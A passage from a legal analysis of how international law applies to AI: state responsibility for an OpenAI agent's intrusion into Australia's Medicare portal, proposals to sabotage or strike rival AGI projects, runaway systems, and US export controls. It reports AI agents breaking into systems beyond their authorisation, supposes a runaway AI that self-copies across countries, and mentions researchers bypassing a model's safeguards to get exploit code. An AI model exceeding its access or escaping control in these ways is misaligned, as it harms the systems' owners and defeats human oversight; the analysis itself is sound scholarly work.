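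Article 5 covers private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority. The Commission's example is a private security firm that runs a prison and disciplines inmates. If the United States had empowered OpenAI by law to inspect foreign computers, the article could apply to what OpenAI did in that role. But a company that researches medicine prices to train a commercial product is not exercising governmental authority, even if it also sells software to the government.

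Article 8 is the most important of the four for AI companies. It attributes conduct to a state when a person or group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ interpreted control strictly in *Nicaragua*. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and helped choose their targets, but the court would not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States without proof that it had effective control of the operations in which they occurred. The court did hold the United States responsible for its own support of the contras.

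Washington's relationship with OpenAI falls far short of this test. In the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, Cory Alpert notes that nobody has suggested Washington ordered the intrusion. Even if the American government funded OpenAI, bought its models and inspected them before release, it wouldn't control a particular training run. In 1999 a UN criminal tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the ICJ rejected it in 2007 as a general rule of attribution. That test would probably make no difference here.

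Article 11 applies when a state later acknowledges conduct and adopts it as its own. When Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it held that the occupation became Iran's act when Iran's leaders approved it and decided to continue it. American officials promote American AI abroad, but promoting a technology is very different from endorsing a break-in, and there is no report that the United States endorsed this one.

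Based on the facts that OpenAI and Australia have published, the intrusion was therefore not an act of the United States. An agent's independence complicates matters when a government is involved from the start. Suppose an American health agency runs an agent itself and asks it for public statistics, but the agent breaks into another state's systems. The agency is an organ of the state, and Article 7 makes a state responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority, so the agency would have trouble blaming its software.

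If the same agency hires OpenAI to find the figures, the answer is less clear. Under the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally accept the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully. The suggested test is whether the unlawful conduct was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. Australia would argue that getting past blocks was part of how the agent found information, while the United States would argue that breaking into systems went clearly beyond the research it requested. Governments could therefore bear less responsibility when they buy AI services than when they run the same models themselves, which seems a poor incentive.

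### Whether the United States failed in due diligence

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to stop a private party. The classic authority is the ICJ's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters that damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The court held that Albania knew about the mines and failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It also held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights.

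Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew. The court refused to infer knowledge from Albania's control of its territory alone, but it allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and the court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's lookouts noticing.

A claim like this would be weak for the Medicare breach. OpenAI itself appears not to have known until August, and there is no public evidence that the American government knew earlier. Many lawyers would also accept proof that a state should have known. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But American officials in June 2026 had no way to observe a private company's training runs.

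The same official would know more now. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company admitted the Australian intrusions in September, and by early October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If another experimental model breaks into a foreign ministry in 2027, the United States could hardly claim it didn't know such runs were dangerous, even if it could still say it didn't know about that particular one.

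The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change makes knowledge of a general danger more important. The court held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard of care is stringent. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions, even though it did not cause them. The care required depends on the severity and foreseeability of the harm, the scientific information available and the state's capabilities. A rich state with the world's leading AI companies would face a demanding standard if a court applied the same reasoning to AI.

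The opinion is about the environment, so it is far from certain that its reasoning extends to cyber operations. The Tallinn experts thought that due diligence also applies to cyber operations, but Britain and New Zealand have said that state practice has not yet established such a rule, and the United States has not accepted one either. UN members have endorsed a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Australia's published view is that a state should take reasonable steps to end such an act if it is aware of the act and able to end it. Even on its own approach, Australia would therefore have to show that the other state was aware.

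It would also have to show the "serious adverse consequences" that the Tallinn Manual requires, and Albanese himself has called the direct effects of the breach minor. The United States would win on that point alone. A stronger case would involve a company whose agents had already caused blackouts abroad and a government that knew this but let the company continue.

What counts as reasonable steps is still unsettled. Reporting rules are the easiest place to start. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that telling Australia was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A home state could easily require such companies to notify foreign victims. Once such laws become common, a state without one will find it harder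 to argue that it took reasonable steps.

### What remedy Australia has

If the United States were responsible, it would have to end the wrongful conduct and make reparation. Reparation can mean restoring the previous situation, paying for damage that can be valued in money, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology. Australia could ask for the cost of its forensic investigation and repairs. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission, and the only remedy it gave Albania was a declaration of the violation.

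Australia couldn't take the United States to the ICJ without US agreement, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in 1985, while the *Nicaragua* case was under way. If the United States had committed a wrong, Australia could take proportionate countermeasures. But the United States probably didn't, so Australia would have to respond within its own obligations. It could, for instance, stop buying OpenAI's products or deny the company permission to build data centres.

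Australia got from OpenAI roughly what a court might have ordered from a state. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admits that its models accessed the sites in ways they were "not authorised to" and apologises. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), Kwon promised immediate notification in future, extra monitoring during training, and a search for other breaches going back to November 2025. A poorer country with fewer customers and no influential parliament might have received only the email.

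### How different facts change the result

The conclusion changes if a government gives the orders. Suppose an American intelligence agency tells OpenAI to send an agent into Australia's Medicare portal. Article 8 attributes the intrusion to the United States, but the United States is responsible only if the intrusion also breaches international law. If the agent only reads files, it does on the African Union's view but not on Britain's. If the agent blocks Medicare payments until Australia repeals a law on American technology companies, the United States has broken the law on both views, because the operation coerces Australia over a decision that belongs to Australia.

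Persuasion is harder to fit into these rules. If the agency uses chatbots to persuade Australians to vote for a particular party, attribution is simple, but coercion is as hard to prove as it is with a flood of AI-written posts. Some scholars think secrecy or systematic deception should make a difference. The argument is strongest when a lie stops people from voting, such as a false claim that polling stations have closed.

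If the company decided on its own to make its model favour a political party, the United States would not be responsible under any of the four articles, and Australia would have to rely on its own electoral law.

| Facts | Act of the United States? | Breach by the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent enters the portal without orders | No | Probably not; due diligence claim weak |
| US agency orders the same intrusion | Yes | Depends on whether sovereignty is a rule in its own right |
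| US agency orders an agent to block payments until Australia changes a law | Yes | Yes, unlawful intervention |
| US agency uses chatbots to win over voters | Yes | Doubtful, unless it stops people voting or alters the count |
| OpenAI makes its model favour a party | No | Probably not |

### Silicon Sovereigns and the power of home states

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks debates about AI focus too much on rivalry between states. In his 2025 essay *Silicon Sovereigns*, he argues that the deeper imbalance is between public governance and private control. Bremmer and Suleyman have a similar worry about a "technopolar" order. Chesterman fears that a "digital oligarchy" may eclipse the international institutions that states built in the twentieth century. He asks who gains from AI, who loses and who decides. International law is a weak basis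 for answering these questions when company executives make the decisions.

The Medicare breach supports part of his argument. OpenAI decided when and how to tell Australia, and it held nearly all of the evidence. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, a job no outside government could do without the company's cooperation. The Australian committee wanted to hear from Altman, who declined to appear and sent Kwon.

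These companies are much less sovereign than the title suggests. OpenAI has offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres in the United States, and Congress could require it to limit its training runs, report incidents or admit inspectors. The White House has reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, which suggests how much influence a home government already has. Countries where the companies do business have some power too. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, Australia plans a regulator that can fine them, and a parliamentary committee wants them to give the country's cyber agency early access to new models as a condition of training frontier models there. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines will deter such rich companies and wants their executives to face criminal liability.

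The reply is more convincing about the United States' ability to act than about its willingness. Chesterman himself has made the point that the governments with the most leverage over AI companies tend to have the least interest in regulating them. An American regulator answers to Americans, who gain from OpenAI's growth and bear only part of the harm when its agents break into foreign systems. Australia can fill some of the gap with its own laws because it is a rich market, but a country that OpenAI could easily leave has to hope that Washington will regulate on its behalf.

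### Liability without fault

States faced a similar problem when they began launching rockets, because victims of a crash abroad had little chance of proving what had gone wrong in the launching country's space programme. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state must pay for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if it took every precaution. The victim has to prove fault only if the damage occurs in space. The convention also covers private launches, because its definition of the launching state includes the country whose territory or facility the rocket used.

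In 1978, Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The settlement did not require an inquiry into who was at fault for the satellite's design. But Canada needed three years of diplomacy to get half of the money, and the Space Liability Convention's claims commission can issue a binding decision only if both sides agree.

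A similar treaty for AI agents would remove most of the difficulties in the Medicare case. Australia wouldn't have to show that the United States controlled OpenAI or knew about the training run, only that an agent from an American developer had caused the damage. The United States would then have a financial reason to supervise its companies, or to make them carry insurance so that taxpayers don't pay. This would address Chesterman's point about leverage and interest.

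The treaty would be harder to write than the one for space. The 1972 convention covers death, injury and damage to property, but Australia mainly lost the time its officials spent on investigation and repairs. Negotiators would have to decide whether copied data or a precautionary shutdown counts as damage. They would also need an equivalent of the launching state. A company in one country may train a model on servers in another and rent it to a customer in a third. Several states could share liability for an agent, as they can for a rocket, but rockets are few and leave from known places. An open-weight model may be running on thousands of machines whose owners have altered it, and victims often couldn't tell where it came from.

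The larger obstacle is getting states to consent. The United States and the Soviet Union, which launched most of the rockets in 1972, both accepted the Space Liability Convention, perhaps because each expected to be a victim as well as a launcher, and because accidents that caused damage on the ground seemed rare. The United States and China would expect many more claims over AI. They might accept strict liability for a narrow class of serious harm, such as damage to hospitals or power grids, before they accepted it for every intrusion.

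### Whether an AI system could bear duties itself

International law doesn't in principle rule out holding the agent itself responsible if nobody at OpenAI chose to enter the portal. In 1949 the ICJ advised that the United Nations, though not a state, had legal personality because states had given it functions that it couldn't perform otherwise. The court also observed that a legal system's subjects need not all have the same rights and duties. States could in theory create a new kind of legal person for AI systems. In a 2020 article on legal personality, Chesterman accepts that most legal systems could do this but finds the usual arguments insufficient to show that they should. The practical objections are serious for today's agents. An agent owns nothing from which to pay compensation, its developer can copy, alter or delete it, and it's unclear whether a duty would belong to the model,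 one running copy or the group of copies working on a task. A company could also use the agent's personality to avoid liability, as some owners use shell companies. These objections would weaken if AI systems came to hold property and make lasting commitments, but the developer would still have been better placed than anyone else to prevent the first break-in.

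## Whether a state may use force or sabotage to stop a rival's AGI project

A government that feared a rival's AGI might break into or bomb the rival's data centres, and several strategists want states to prepare for this. A strike on a data centre that has not yet produced AGI would almost certainly break international law, and so would much sabotage. The UN Security Council could authorise an attack, but the United States and China could each veto it.

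### Proposals for stopping a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar stand-off over superintelligence, because a state that builds one will either lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Rivals have a reason to wreck the project in either case, and a government that expects them to wreck it has less reason to start.

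The paper sets out escalating steps for a government worried about a rival's AGI project. The government would first spy on the project. It could then use hackers or insiders to secretly sabotage training runs, openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and eventually fire missiles at the data centres or widen the conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles will probably be unnecessary, but they want governments to develop more cyberattacks for this purpose, make each step clear to their rivals and build data centres far from cities.

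This kind of deterrence may not last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance technology may make secret sabotage impossible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, governments could threaten each other only with missiles.

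*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by former White House official Jacob Stokes, caused more alarm. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it on August 27. One of its nine recommendations is to run an exercise that tests "when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI". Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. News outlets reported in September that the report proposed bombing Chinese data centres, but that is not among its recommendations.

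Stokes discusses strikes in the body of the report. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him describing missiles and bombs as the final option and "the most dangerous". He also wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The report therefore treats strikes as an option to study. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated database entry, instead calls them a recommendation. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an opinion piece in a Chinese state newspaper, compares such talk to terrorism and warns that any country's computers or power grids could become targets once somebody labels them a strategic threat.

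The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent superintelligence, has drafted a treaty whose Article XII would let the parties take "protective actions" against any state that is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty's terms, even one that never joined. These actions could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on hardware. Except in emergencies, a party should first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to act proportionately, explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The article is based on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and says that the speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions".

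### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. The Charter makes two exceptions, for self-defence and for action that the Security Council authorises. Firing a missile at another country's data centre is plainly a use of force.

CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* describes Iranian strikes in early 2026 on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, which disrupted services from banking to consumer apps. According to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli attack in February. The strikes show that missiles can reach data centres and that civilians suffer when they do. But Iran was already at war, so the strikes are poor evidence on whether a state may start a war over AGI.

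Article 2(4) also forbids threats of force. The ICJ advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if the force threatened would itself be unlawful. This is a problem for MAIM, because deterrence requires each side to announce what it will do. A nuclear power can say that it is threatening force only in self-defence after an attack, but a government that promises to bomb a data centre unless its rival stops training a model is threatening to strike first. That threat could break the law even if the government never carries it out.

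### Self-defence against a data centre

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force. Suppose American intelligence concludes that a data centre in Inner Mongolia may produce AGI within a year, and sees no sign that China plans to attack anyone. Training a model is not a use of force. If Article 51 means what it appears to mean, the United States has no right to strike.

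Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, accept a right to act before an attack lands. They usually trace this right to the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that supplied rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the ship on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force must not be excessive. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

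The strike in Inner Mongolia would fail every part of Webster's test. A year leaves plenty of time to deliberate. Washington would also have other means, such as negotiating or speeding up its own research. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to stop a rival's project.

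It is also unclear what attack the United States would be defending itself against. CNAS stresses that AGI alone would not make China dominant, and China's leaders would still have to decide to attack.

A strike might not achieve much. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* estimates that destroying either country's AI chips would set that country back roughly one to five years. The country could shorten the delay considerably by nationalising the surviving chips. A delay could still be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate, but that gain is small compared with the risk of war between nuclear powers.

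Lawyers usually call force pre-emptive when it is used against an attack that is about to begin, and preventive when it is used against a danger that may develop later. But the US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemptive" for action against threats whose time and place were uncertain, and Article XII uses the word in a similarly broad way. Bombing a data centre a year before it may produce AGI would be preventive force, which most states and international lawyers regard as unlawful without the Security Council's approval.

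### Osirak and Resolution 487

The closest precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, on June 7, 1981. Israel told the Security Council that Iraq intended to make bombs with the reactor and use them against Israel. It said the reactor would soon begin operating, and that bombing it after that would spread radiation over Baghdad. A government might similarly argue that it had to stop a rival's AGI project before the danger became real, because it would be too late to act afterward.

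The Council unanimously rejected this in Resolution 487. It condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's ambassador told the Council that there had been no armed attack on Israel and no instant or overwhelming necessity. The United States voted in favour but explained its vote more narrowly, saying that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

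When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, international inspectors were monitoring it. A lawyer defending an attack on an AGI project could argue that Osirak was less dangerous because outsiders could check it, whereas nobody inspects AI data centres for signs of AGI. But Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No treaty forbids China or the United States from building AGI, so an attacker couldn't claim to be enforcing one.

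Later practice has made the precedent less clear. When Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, few governments protested and the Council did nothing, though Syria denied that the building was a reactor. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Israel and Iran were already fighting, and many lawyers rejected the American claim. These cases suggest that governments condemn preventive attacks less consistently than they did in 1981, but they don't show that states have accepted a new rule.

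The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack on Osirak led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that was harder to monitor. A state that lost a data centre might likewise scatter its chips and hide its next project.

### Whether irreversible harm should relax the test

Supporters of a looser test argue that Webster's was designed for threats that people could see coming. A government can watch an army gather at its border and still have time to respond. But if a superintelligence could disable a country's weapons within hours, the last chance to resist might come before any sign of an attack. In that case, they argue, Webster's test would allow self-defence only after it had become impossible.

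Some governments already apply imminence more flexibly. In 2017 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, endorsed a list of factors that includes how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether the state will get another chance to prevent it. The Tallinn Manual on cyber operations takes a similar approach when it discusses the last window of opportunity to act. Under this approach, the threat of very large and permanent harm might justify acting earlier and on weaker evidence.

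But Wright and the Tallinn experts were discussing attacks that somebody was planning. With AGI, the government has to guess whether several things will happen, of which an attack is only the last. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that the data centre produces AGI within a year, a 20% chance that this AGI would let China disarm the United States, and a 10% chance that China would then do it. The chance of all three is 1%. Someone who fears permanent subjugation might still want to act on that chance, but a rule that permitted war on such odds would permit many wars.

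Governments would also have trouble finding good evidence of a rival's AGI project. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises Stokes's warning that AI is in many ways harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Chips, power supplies and skilled engineers all have ordinary civilian uses, so their presence doesn't prove that a secret project exists, and a state that attacked would be acting largely on suspicion.

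Every state could use a looser rule on preventive force, and the United States would have the most to lose from it at first. American models have led China's by several months on AISI's cyber tests, so under such a rule China would have the earlier claim to use force. TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in bombing a data centre in Texas. In 2004, a UN panel of senior officials stated the general objection to preventive force: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." It advised governments to take the evidence for any preventive action to the Security Council.

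The objection is convincing for a project that might produce AGI. The case for force would be much stronger if intelligence reports showed that a government had a working system and had ordered it to disable another state's nuclear weapons. But that attack would already be imminent even by fairly traditional standards, so the threatened state wouldn't need a looser rule to justify force.

### A runaway system on another state's territory

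AI might also do harm that no government wants. Suppose a company near Shanghai loses control of an AI system, and the system shuts down power grids abroad, killing hospital patients. The United States might rely on the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state that has suffered an armed attack by a private group may use force against the group on another state's territory if that state will not or cannot stop the group. The United States and several allies used this argument to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria from 2014 without Syria's consent.

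Many states reject the doctrine or have never endorsed it, partly because it lets powerful countries decide when weaker ones have failed to govern their own territory. The ICJ has not accepted it. In 2005 the court ruled against Uganda, which had sent troops into the Congo and claimed self-defense against rebels. The court left open how the law treats large-scale attacks by such groups.

Even governments that accept the doctrine might struggle to apply it to a runaway AI. The doctrine widens the range of possible attackers but still requires an armed attack or the imminent threat of one. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the ICJ asked whether attacks on American ships had been aimed at the United States. A power failure caused by software that nobody controls is perhaps closer to an accident than to an armed attack.

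Before using force, the United States would also have to ask China to switch the system off. China would probably agree, since the system would endanger China as well. Force would make most sense if a government refused while the damage continued. It would make much less sense if the system had copied itself to servers in 20 countries, because bombing the servers in one country would leave the rest running.

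### Force that nobody intended

A state may also deploy an AI agent that does more damage than planned. Most legal writers think a state breaches Article 2(4) only if it intends to use force. But Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a state breaches the article when its conduct causes sufficiently serious forcible effects, even if the state neither intended them nor was careless.

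Most writers who require intention mean hostile intent towards the particular state that is harmed. On their view, if an American agency sends an agent to spy on a Chinese laboratory and the agent starts a fire that kills the staff, the United States has not used force unlawfully. If the agency deliberately uses software to wreck a laboratory in China and the software spreads to a power station in Vietnam, the United States has unlawfully used force against China but not against Vietnam. Buchan thinks this view leaves victims unprotected against machines that often do what nobody intended, and that victims could rarely prove a foreign government's intent.

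Both sides cite the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by an aircraft using an outdated map. China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaching Article 2(4), and the other writers treat this as evidence that the article does not cover accidents. Buchan replies that China called the bombing an attack and a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. This evidence is suggestive at best, because governments condemning a bombing seldom specify which element of a rule they have in mind.

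Buchan's evidence from recent statements on cyber operations is better. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", which implies that intention isn't essential. He limits responsibility through causation instead. The American government, for example, has said that a cyber operation must "proximately result in" the harm. The causal link is direct if a saboteur's agent overheats a data centre and the building burns down, but much weaker if the agent corrupts a model that a hospital buys two years later and a patient dies.

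Buchan's rule applies only when the conduct counts as a state's own, so it would not have made the United States responsible for the Medicare breach. But the rule matters for MAIM, because governments would probably use AI agents for the sabotage. After OpenAI's incidents in 2026, a government could hardly say it didn't expect an agent to exceed its instructions.

### Sabotage without bombs

States have long sabotaged their rivals' nuclear programmes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear research and American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme. The best-documented cyber case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The first Tallinn Manual's experts agreed in 2013 that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

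Most steps on the MAIM ladder would do less visible damage than Stuxnet. Buchan observes that a growing number of states would count a cyber operation as force even without physical damage, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. He thinks deleting data or disabling a network can qualify, but that merely planting software capable of an attack does not.

| Step | Example | Likely legal position |
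|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading researchers' messages | No general ban in peacetime; some states see a breach of sovereignty |
| Secret sabotage | Corrupting a training run | Arguably unlawful intervention; force only if the effects are serious |
| Open cyberattack | Wrecking a cooling system or power plant | Probably force if the damage is serious |
| Missile strike | Destroying a data centre | Force |

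A state may take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act, only to make a wrongdoer stop, and the countermeasure may not involve force. Building AGI breaks no rule, so a rival can't excuse sabotaging the project as a countermeasure. Stokes has argued that China's alleged theft of American technology would justify stealing Chinese AGI technology in return. Even if China did commit such thefts, the law on countermeasures doesn't let a victim take something of equal value as revenge.

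The plea of necessity is more promising because it doesn't require an earlier wrong. Under the International Law Commission's Article 25, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril" and doing so doesn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. The ICJ applied these conditions strictly in 1997, when Hungary cited environmental dangers to justify abandoning a joint dam project with Slovakia. The court found the dangers too uncertain, but added that a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable.

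That last point helps people who believe superintelligence would certainly be catastrophic, but they would have to convince a court, and the evidence doesn't establish that certainty. A state also can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, so the United States would struggle to use the plea against a race to AGI that its own companies are leading. Nor can necessity excuse aggression, because the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, a rule that states can't set aside, even by agreement. At most, the plea might cover limited sabotage by a state with no AGI project of its own.

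### The Security Council and the veto

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can decide that a situation threatens international peace, impose sanctions and authorise force. It doesn't have to wait for an attack, and it interprets threats to peace broadly enough that in 2014 it counted the Ebola epidemic in West Africa as one. It could therefore order a state to close an AGI project and authorise others to bomb the data centre if the state refused.

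Such a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes under Chapter VII, so China or the United States could veto action against its own data centres. The General Assembly can recommend measures when the Council is deadlocked, but it can't order a state to shut anything down.

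The veto also protects a permanent member that attacks unlawfully. The Council was able to condemn Israel's strike on Osirak because the United States did not veto the resolution. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, it could block any resolution against itself, as it did in 1986 when it vetoed a draft calling for compliance with the *Nicaragua* judgment. The strike would still be illegal, but China would have to rely on its own response.

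In practice, the Security Council could authorise force only against countries that have neither a veto nor a protector with one. Brazil or India might have to close an AGI project while the United States and China were free to continue theirs. The safety argument could be the same for all four, but the burden would fall on states that already have less say over AGI.

### Whether a treaty could authorise force

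States worried about superintelligence can bind themselves by treaty, but they can't lawfully authorise one another to attack a country that hasn't joined. A treaty creates no obligations for non-parties, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm. The UN Charter also prevails over its members' other agreements. Article XII could therefore authorise force against a non-party only where the Charter already allowed it, so the authorisation would be unnecessary.

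Under MIRI's draft, the parties agree not to treat proper protective actions as aggression. That promise would bind only the parties. If they bombed the data centres of a state that had refused to join, that would probably be an armed attack, and the state could lawfully defend itself with force.

Whether one party to a treaty may use force against another is harder to judge, because a state can consent to foreign military action on its own territory. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in member states in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can consent years in advance, and about what happens if it later objects. A party to MIRI's treaty would very likely object to the bombing of its data centres, even if it had consented by signing. A safer draft would let the parties inspect one another's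 computing power, impose agreed penalties and refer serious breaches to the Security Council. If the United States and China both joined, they might be willing to let the Council act against a third country's project, but each could still veto action against its own.

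## Whether a state may withhold AI from others

A government that won't attack a rival's data centres can still refuse to supply them, and international law mostly allows this. World trade rules formally restrict such refusals but contain a broad security exception. The texts on science and development that poorer countries could cite either don't bind the United States or require much less than access to a model.

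### Where a state can cut access

Chips are the easiest part of AI to withhold because they are physical goods from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. A government can require a licence for each sale and refuse it. Chips a country already owns keep working, but they become outdated within a few years. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce the controls by tracking goods and serial numbers.

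Cloud computing lets a customer rent chips without importing them. A Malaysian company can train a model in an Oregon data centre, and only data crosses the border. The US Commerce Department has traditionally treated this as a service outside its export regulations, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend those regulations to foreign remote access to controlled technology (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

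Access to a finished model is the quickest kind to cut, because the developer can block a customer, a country or everyone within hours. But nobody can recall published weights once people have downloaded them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives this as the reason open-weight models have escaped export restrictions. A government could still forbid a developer to publish its next model, which would leave foreign users with a working system that gradually became outdated.

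### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the United States began requiring licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), the decision got "remarkably little media attention".

The Biden administration tried to extend the controls to most of the world in January 2025, days before it left office. Its AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Switzerland and Poland, faced a national cap of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data-centre operators. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most capable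 closed models.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Reddie notes that the department also doesn't enforce the licensing requirement for weights.

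The licence requirements of 2022 and 2023 remain in force. They cover advanced chips for China, for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere and for some other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates. The United States has repeatedly changed what China may buy. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market, and that summer it allowed the chip again. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to sell the stronger H200 case by case, with conditions including independent testing and a limit on volume. It still presumes refusal for Nvidia's best chips. Brazil can now buy chips that the Diffusion Rule would have rationed, but only because the United States changed its policy.

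### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

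On the evening of June 12 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that took effect at once. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign national access, even inside the United States. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, and that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The order exempted foreigners with permanent residence in the United States but covered Anthropic's own staff on temporary visas.

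Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The list included more than 100 organisations, according to Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models*. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline.

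The order discriminated against foreigners, but the shutdown of Fable 5 affected everyone equally. But American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners when the controls ended. A foreign engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5 before a foreign bank could.

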